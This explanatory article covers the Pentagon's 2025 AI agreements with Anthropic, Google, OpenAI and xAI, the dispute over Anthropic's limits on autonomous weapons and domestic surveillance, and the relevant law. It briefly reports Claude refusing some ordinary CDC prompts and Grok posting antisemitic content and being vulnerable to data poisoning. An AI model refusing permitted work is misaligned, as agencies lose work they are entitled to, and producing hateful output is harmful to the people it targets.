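# Frontier AI developers' US defense contracts and the dispute over their usage restrictions

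## What are usage restrictions, and how did AI developers come to allow military work?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell those models to the US Department of Defense, and some forbid certain uses in their contracts. In July 2025 the department gave four developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) agreements worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accepted most of that demand but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress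 created to keep saboteurs out of military information systems. Anthropic sued. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., left in force another that rested on a different statute.

The department, commonly known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court papers use that name.

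A usage restriction is a contract term in which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. The same language model can process procurement orders, analyze intelligence, help plan an operation or write code for a cyberattack. A developer that objects to one of these uses but wants to sell the model for the others has to forbid that use in the terms of sale or build the restriction into the model itself.

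### How a model reaches a military user

AI developers can supply the military directly or through other companies. Anthropic signed its first direct contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2025, and agreed to look for uses and eventually design a prototype service, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened its lawsuit. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through other companies since 2024.

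Government agencies could also get AI models through cloud providers. In mid-2024 Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services meant for government work, and in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. An agency that buys this way gets the model from Amazon, on infrastructure that already meets the government's security standards.

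The military can also get a model through another company's product. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, built Claude into the workflows that its customers run on classified networks, as Anthropic noted when it announced the 2025 award. In such cases the Pentagon has a contract with a prime contractor, which has its own contract with the developer, and the developer's usage restrictions still apply. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later cited the terms of its "existing contract with our Prime contractor" in a written account of his complaints about the company. Anthropic's conditions for sales through resellers also require the customer to follow the Usage Policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about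 its compliance.

Any of these routes can lead to an unclassified or a classified network, which require different approvals. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Classified projects required further approval. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and did so while the usage restrictions were in force.

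### Three layers of limits

A developer can restrict military uses it opposes through the model's training, the filters and monitors that run alongside the model, and the contract.

Developers train models to follow certain values and refuse certain requests, but training only makes this behavior more likely. A model draws each answer from a probability distribution, as Anthropic explained to the court, so it may give different answers to the same prompt. Developers can also train models to refuse less often, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a set of models it built for national security customers.

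Filters and monitors are software, separate from the model, that inspects its inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes block it. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* also allows it to warn customers it suspects of violations, and to slow or end their access. According to the District Court, Claude Gov has only one monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

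Developers can restrict a model's use through technical safeguards such as training, filters and monitoring, which act on what the model does, or through contract terms, in which the customer promises not to do certain things. The court found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It is unclear how far such a promise can restrain a customer the seller cannot monitor.

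In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. Technical safeguards can stop a customer nobody meant to stop, while a contract term lets forbidden prompts through, and the developer learns of them afterwards, if at all.

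The parties have not always distinguished between these things. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two restrictions and called them "safeguards", though on Pentagon systems they were contract clauses.

### How the developers' rules changed

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare" in a rewrite that it said was meant to make the policy clearer. The new policy still barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said that the ban on weapons, injury and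 the destruction of property also applied to the military. But OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and Felix cited cybersecurity tools that it planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Robson's *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (2024), the company said that communications surveillance also remained forbidden.

The policy now restricted what customers did rather than who they were. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons and waging war are legal to various extents. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suspected that the narrower wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in the strict sense. She thought that distinction was disingenuous, because a weapon is part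 of the command systems around it. But the old ban may have been weaker than it looked. In 2023, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and Microsoft, a major defense contractor, was reselling OpenAI's tools.

Google's pledge was older and came out of a 2018 employee protest against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone surveillance. Google did not renew the contract and wrote a set of AI principles in response to the outcry, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group. The principles listed weapons under "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Google also renounced technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

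Google removed both promises on February 4, 2025. When reporters asked why, it pointed them to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. The post did not mention the old promises, as The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) noted. The new text, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), instead commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The company said these would keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) dismissed the mention of human rights as "almost meaningless". That is harsh, but Google did replace a list of things it would not build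 with procedures that, alone, do not rule out any particular contract.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, appears never to have published a general ban on military work, so it had none to withdraw.

Anthropic instead kept its public prohibitions and made exceptions for governments by contract. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15 of that year, prohibited customers from designing weapons or using its services to "utilize" them, and from covertly tracking or targeting people. The tracking and targeting ban included "battlefield management applications", and the policy made no exception to either ban for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, 2024, reworded both bans slightly. It dropped "utilize" from the line on weapons but still prohibited facilitating any act of violence. More importantly, it added a clause letting Anthropic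 agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", to suit their public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the restrictions and safeguards adequate.

The earliest exceptions were narrow. They allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. Its bans on the design or use of weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a level in the company's own system for matching safety precautions to a model's risks.

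Anthropic then changed its models too. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partners' platforms in March 2025, and Anthropic announced the models publicly on June 6 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Anthropic restricted access to customers working in classified environments and suggested uses including strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment. It had used feedback from agencies to make the models better at handling intelligence documents, the languages those agencies need and cybersecurity data. The company wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

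The District Court found that by January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The permission for offensive cyber operations stands out because in 2024 Anthropic had kept its ban on malicious cyber operations even for governments. Readers could not have inferred these permissions from the public policy, which in its current version still bars ordinary customers from building software for targeting or fire control and from using Claude for battlefield management. Anthropic loosened its rules mostly in contracts, whereas OpenAI and Google did so in public documents that anyone could compare with earlier versions. The lawsuit put much of the detail of Anthropic's changes on record.

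### The two red lines

Two uses stayed forbidden throughout. The public wording of these restrictions, which became known as the two red lines, varies with the document.

| Document | On weapons | On surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-specific policy, as the District Court quoted a description of it | "lethal autonomous warfare" | "mass surveillance of Americans" |
| Amodei, February 26, 2026 | "fully autonomous weapons" | "mass domestic surveillance" |
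| Anthropic's complaint, March 9, 2026 | "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" | "surveillance of Americans en masse" |

The differences in wording affect what the restrictions cover. "Domestic" refers to a place and "Americans" to people, so a foreign student in Ohio falls within the first term but may not fall within the second. The reverse is true of an American living abroad. On weapons, Amodei had in mind systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of a target and the attack on it. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" might also cover a weapon that selects a target and fires by itself while an operator watches and can abort, but such a weapon is hardly "without human oversight".

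In its complaint, Anthropic maintained that its Usage Policy had always prohibited both uses "by its terms". The public policies of 2023 and 2024 did so only indirectly. Neither contains either phrase, but both had broader bans on designing weapons of any sort and on tracking anyone without consent. The red lines appear to be what remained of those bans after Anthropic made its exceptions for the Pentagon.

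The remaining restrictions were fairly narrow. Amodei supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and allowed that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable to run them. He objected to surveillance of Americans on civil liberties grounds. The government is already allowed to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at a scale the law did not anticipate. Anthropic also worried about errors in such surveillance, which better models might reduce. But more capable models would worsen the civil liberties problem, Amodei's main concern about surveillance, even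 as they weakened his case against fully autonomous weapons.

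## What did the Pentagon buy from the four developers in 2025?

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed four prototype agreements worth up to $800 million in total and committed about 1% of that sum at signing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the department's use of data and AI, made all four awards. OpenAI received the first on June 16, the same day it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing public-sector work under one name (OpenAI, 2025). The next day, a CDAO official said more such partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop. Anthropic, Google and xAI received their awards on July 14.

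The contract notices describe the work only in general terms. Each company was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in "enterprise" domains, meaning the department's internal business. The three July entries in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) are identical apart from the company details and agreement numbers. One names AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, instead of xAI. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company xAI contracts through, because the CDAO listed xAI among its four partners and no other notice fits.

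In its own, slightly more specific announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Doug Matty, who ran the office, expected to use commercial AI in warfighting and intelligence as well as in business systems, so the companies knew from the start that the work could go well beyond administrative uses. Neither the notices nor the announcement mentions any restriction on use.

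### An agreement outside the usual procurement rules

All four awards are "other transaction agreements" for prototypes. The name comes from the statute, which lets the department enter into transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but legally binding way to fund new technology without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts.

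In an ordinary procurement, the Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies many of the clauses, including those on accounting, patents and the government's right to end the contract early. The parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate most of these points themselves. OpenAI's agreement, for example, is exempt from federal cost accounting standards and does not require a subcontracting plan. If the department awarded the prototype competitively and the company completes it successfully, the law also allows a follow-on production contract without a new competition. A developer might reasonably value that prospect more than the prototype money.

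The two sides can also negotiate what the customer may do with the product. In 2025 they had no required wording on the subject, because Hegseth did not order the "any lawful use" clause until January 2026. Ordinary purchases can include a developer's usage restrictions too, since federal rules have long directed agencies to buy commercial software under the vendor's normal license, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The prototype agreement differed in leaving more of the other terms open to negotiation at the same time.

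The flexibility worried some critics because certain experimental and research contracts may not require testing or a risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier criticized OpenAI's rewritten policy, argued in comments published by the AI Now Institute that the CDAO's projects needed both, because the office had said they would address critical national security challenges. She wanted an independent assessment of the companies' claims, which she called a core requirement for military systems. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that other experts doubted the Pentagon had the staff for such an assessment. The Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office, and the experts did not know whether the CDAO still employed anyone to work on responsible AI.

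### The ceiling and the money

The $200 million figure in most headlines is a ceiling, the most the department can pay under an agreement. An obligation is money the department has legally committed but may not have paid yet.

| Company in the notice | Announced | Obligated at signing | End date in the federal record | Record last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector | June 16, 2025 | $1,999,998 | June 15, 2027 | March 31, 2026 |
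| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |
| Google Public Sector | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |
| AIQ Phase (xAI) | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | August 15, 2025 |

The department obligated a total of $7,999,992 to the four developers. That is less than it committed to a single Army contract for building renovations, which it listed on the day it announced the three July awards. The renovation contract was worth $9,972,000, and the department obligated all of it at once.

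OpenAI's award has turned out less different from the Pentagon's other big technology contracts than Breaking Defense (2025) suggested when OpenAI won it. Those contracts often advertise huge sums but spread them over many years, whereas OpenAI was supposed to finish in about one year and the department had committed nearly $2 million immediately. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, the department had still obligated only about $2 million by the end of March 2026, more than nine months into the work. It had also moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the agreement's recorded value by one dollar.

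That recorded value is about $2 million. The $200 million ceiling appears in the department's announcement, but the record lists the agreement as already fully funded, so the department would apparently have to amend it to spend much more. OpenAI got a larger commitment from US Cyber Command, which signed a one-year agreement in October 2025 for training on an AI platform and obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

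The evidence on the other three developers is older. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590015*, on the agreements with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase respectively, all date from August 2025. The department may have committed more since then. None of the records shows how much it has paid, and the public does not know what any of the four companies built. As of September 2025, the department had not acknowledged any work awarded under the agreements.

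### The questions about xAI's award

xAI's award drew more criticism than the others. The company had apologized only days earlier for antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok, as AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) pointed out. Its owner was also an awkward beneficiary. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, set the award against Musk's recent work for the Trump administration, in which he had cut other companies' government business.

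Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth about the award in September 2025. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI was supposed to do, and who would be held responsible for any failures Grok caused. Warren worried that Musk could use the contract to collect sensitive data, and that the department might later find it hard to switch suppliers. She also objected to Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler", had given false information about historical events, and seemed to lack the usual safety filters.

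Warren's evidence of favoritism was circumstantial. The Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Analysts thought xAI lacked the track record that usually wins such work. A late addition does not prove that Musk intervened, and the federal record lists the award as competed, on the same financial terms as the others. But the record does not show how xAI came to be included, and the Pentagon did not explain this publicly. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department answers members of Congress directly.

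Warren (2026) raised the 2025 award again the following March, after reports that the Pentagon would allow Grok on classified systems. This time she had a more specific security concern. She cited Wall Street Journal reporting that people who had reviewed Grok for the government found it more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. She asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual testing and evaluation.

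### Low prices and security approvals

The prototype agreements were for developing new uses of AI. Pentagon employees had other ways to get existing models. When it announced the July awards, the CDAO noted that military commands and headquarters staff could already use several models through an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage. The CDAO had also built models into the department's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested in 2018.

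The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated prices for the whole federal government. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. On September 25, GSA (2025) offered xAI's Grok for 42 cents per agency and called it the final frontier model to join its list, which implies that Google's Gemini was already on it.

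At these prices, the developers were clearly not selling for immediate revenue. They may have hoped that government employees would come to depend on their products, and OpenAI's next offer fits that explanation. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month but still charged for usage, at half the normal rate. A government that used the models heavily would pay far more than a dollar.

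Whatever a license costs, an agency can put sensitive information into a model only if the product has a security authorization. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common standards for cloud services across the government, and the Pentagon adds its own scale of "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, while level 6 and above are for classified networks. Claude received approvals for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

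Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance applies to the company and allows it to support classified projects, whereas an authorization applies to a particular product on a particular kind of network. A developer can hold either one without the other. Neither gives the department a right to use the model in ways the developer's contract forbids.

### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give all its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced that Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on the site, at Impact Level 5. Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to start using the site immediately.

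Gemini was the only model from the four developers on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. The Pentagon announced on December 22 that Grok would arrive in early 2026 with real-time information from Musk's social network, X, according to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI’s Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*. Six Democratic senators objected in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). They asked whether the department had compared Grok with other models, and whether X or any other third party would see what service members typed into it. They also asked whether SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a defense contractor, would gain access, as it had just acquired xAI.

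Grok and ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributed part of the wait for ChatGPT to months of security testing. Grok was added under the name Starshield AI, after SpaceX's brand for government work. The department's description of ChatGPT Mil, quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, is mostly about paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

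MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million people, out of a workforce of over three million, had used GenAI.mil by the end of August. These figures measure how widely the department has distributed AI, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. In July, Warren (2026) made a similar objection to the department's May 1 press release about its new agreements for classified networks. She wrote that the release's only evidence of success was the amount of use, which was then more than 1.3 million people and tens of millions of prompts.

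Claude was not among the three models. The Pentagon and Anthropic had begun discussing its addition to GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified office work, in the fall of 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic during those talks to remove all of its usage restrictions. The dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance started there. The department was unlikely to run weapons from GenAI.mil, but the clause it wanted would have let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

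## What does "any lawful use" mean, and what does the law already forbid?

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand from GenAI.mil to the whole department. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, in an AI strategy issued that day (Department of War, 2026). The order required almost the same term that officials had been seeking in negotiations with Anthropic since the fall.

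Hegseth did not define AI services in the order, set a minimum contract value or explain what should happen to existing contracts. The order's broad wording seems to cover a purchase from Palantir that includes Claude as well as a purchase from Anthropic. Its coverage of the 2025 prototype agreements is less clear, because they are not legally ordinary contracts, but nothing in the strategy suggests that Hegseth meant to exclude them.

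Hegseth gave his reason in one sentence, writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Elsewhere in the strategy, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite behave as intended. A department that plans to replace its models this often has a practical reason to want the same terms from every vendor, because it would otherwise have to check a new set of rules with each replacement.

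President Trump gave a more principled reason in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. The memorandum attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. On this view, a vendor that forbids a lawful operation is making a decision that belongs to people whom voters can remove. Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable a system troops depend on or prevent its use.

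An "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's own limits from the contract, leaving the law as the only limit. Defense One (2026) took it to mean that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard the department applies to force in general. How much the clause matters depends on what the law forbids and who interprets it.

### A similar clause for civilian agencies

GSA, the central purchasing agency, proposed a similar clause in 2026 but had not adopted it by late July. Its first draft, published on March 6, required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. The draft went further than Hegseth's order by covering technical safeguards as well as usage policies. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), it said that an AI system "must not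 refuse to produce data outputs" because of its vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm expected this to limit filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires.

The draft would have overridden conflicting commercial terms and made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though it had accepted the provider's terms in a click-through agreement it could not negotiate.

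GSA had planned to add the clause to its standard government-wide contracts in an update called Refresh 31. After industry requests, it left the clause out of that update and moved the comment deadline from March 20 to April 3 (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). On June 17 it published a revision and changed the clause's title to refer to safeguarding data within large language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. The revision was still a proposal on July 20, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it for contractors.

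### What the law leaves open on weapons

No treaty or federal statute bans autonomous weapons as a class. The law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, whatever weapon they use, but do not require a person to approve each shot.

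The Department of Defense sets out the more specific rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when such a weapon uses force.

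The directive's requirement for an appropriate level of human judgment is looser than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level could vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. Suppose a commander releases drones over a desert for two hours, set to attack mobile radars. The directive can be satisfied without anyone approving the individual strikes if the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target with enough knowledge of how the drones behave. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably have kept Claude from running those drones.

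*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision did not add a ban. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

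The directive does impose a demanding review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. According to the Department of War's website, the main requirements are that the weapon comply with the law of war and perform reliably under realistic conditions, and that any AI in it follow the department's ethical principles for AI. The reliability requirement directly addresses Amodei's worry about unreliable models.

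Some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision do not need the review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Congress took up a provision, summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that requires the secretary to report each waiver to the defense committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

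A language model may also fall outside the rules because it is not a weapon. If Claude ranks a list of targets and an officer approves each one, a missile fired at one of those targets counts as semi-autonomous at most, however little time the officer spent on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Hegseth's January strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

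### A rule the department can rewrite

A directive binds everyone below the officials who issue it. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version, and a successor can replace it without congressional approval. A replacement may change which uses an "any lawful use" clause permits, even if the contract's wording stays the same.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days from June 5, until about September 3, to update the directive, and required him to review it every year. In mid-June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the department would manage the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) worried about shorter testing and any change that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called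 for tighter definitions. No new version appeared to be public by early December.

A revision could make the rules stricter. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and annual reviews would suit a technology that changes this fast. But the January strategy suggests the department may loosen the rules instead. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute, which on its face includes Directive 3000.09. He also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to align all existing AI policy with the strategy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) took the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

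*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons that recognize targets or see through camouflage. Directive 3000.09 relies on some of the same principles as the guidelines, but this does not prove that anyone broke the directive.

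### What the law leaves open on surveillance

The Constitution and statutes, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite, limit surveillance of Americans. Their limits are strictest for intercepting communications and forcing companies to hand over records, and much looser for buying data.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the government to get a warrant first. Courts generally ask whether the government intruded where people reasonably expect privacy. For decades the Supreme Court held that people give up this expectation when they share information with a company, such as a bank or phone carrier. The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from a carrier without a warrant. It ruled five to four that this was a search because such records reveal so much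 about a person's life. The majority called its decision narrow and did not consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence purposes inside the United States. To target an American, an agency generally has to persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Congress loosened the act in 2008 with Section 702, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual court orders. Agencies could therefore also pick up messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. Congress tightened the act in 2015 by banning the bulk collection of phone records. But these rules mostly do not apply when an agency buys data from a willing seller, because the agency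 is not wiretapping anyone or forcing a company to produce records.

Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only in certain categories and under procedures approved by the attorney general. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. This restricts the Pentagon, but the order separately allows agencies to collect publicly available information, and the department's 2016 manual for applying the order counts any information the public can buy as publicly available. A president can also amend the order without Congress.

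These rules leave a gap for commercial data. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government without legal process. It does not stop a weather app from selling its users' locations to a data broker, or the broker from selling them to a government agency. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, that it bought phone location data, some of it from phones in the United States. The agency did not believe that *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy this data.

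### An example with a million phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location records from the phones of a million Americans. The records carry advertising IDs instead of names. The agency then has a language model work out who owns each phone and write a profile of that person.

| Step | Legal status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An app sells its users' locations to a broker | Mostly lawful | No general federal privacy law forbids it, though some state laws and consumer-protection cases restrict it |
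| The agency buys the records | Contested, but agencies treat it as lawful | *Carpenter* dealt with records the government had demanded, not bought. Pentagon rules require an authorized mission and extra review for large or sensitive collections |
| The model identifies the owners from where the phones spend the night | Contested | No federal statute clearly forbids it, but it undoes the anonymity of the data |
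| The model adds web browsing and other purchased records to build profiles | Contested | Each record may be lawful to hold, while the combination reveals far more |
| The agency keeps files on people because they attend protests or a mosque | Barred, with narrow exceptions | The First Amendment and the Privacy Act of 1974 |
| The agency listens to the calls of people the model flags | Barred without a court order, except in emergencies | The Fourth Amendment and FISA |

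A language model matters most in the two middle steps, where the law is least settled. One decision suggests that the analysis itself can require a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police program that photographed most of the city from the air by day. People appeared only as dots, but the police could combine the images with other information to deduce who went where, and the court held that accessing the data was a search. An agency's lawyers could distinguish the case because Baltimore gathered the images itself for police work, while a broker sells data to any customer.

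The agency's purpose also matters. It would have a defensible case if it were looking for foreign spies and could explain why it needed so many records. If it only wanted to know about the daily activities of a million Americans, Executive Order 12333 appears to forbid the collection. But a lawyer could argue that the relevant sentence of the order restricts foreign intelligence collection and not publicly available information, which is a separate category.

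Anthropic's restriction would have barred the agency from using Claude to build these profiles, provided both sides agreed that the profiles amounted to mass surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause lets the agency take every contested step if its own lawyers approve. OpenAI accepted the clause but negotiated additional wording on surveillance.

A court may eventually disagree with those lawyers, but a ruling can take years when a program is secret. Starting in 2006, the National Security Agency collected the phone records of most Americans under orders from the FISA court, which accepted the government's reading of the statute. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the program. A vendor with an "any lawful use" clause would have had no obvious basis to object during those nine years.

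### Is the existing law enough?

The department's argument is more convincing on weapons. On paper, Directive 3000.09 already covers most of what would worry a developer about unreliable models. The reviewers also know more about weapons than a software company does, and they can see the classified test results. But the department wrote these protections and can waive or remove them. Anthropic's restriction would have been most useful if the directive became weaker.

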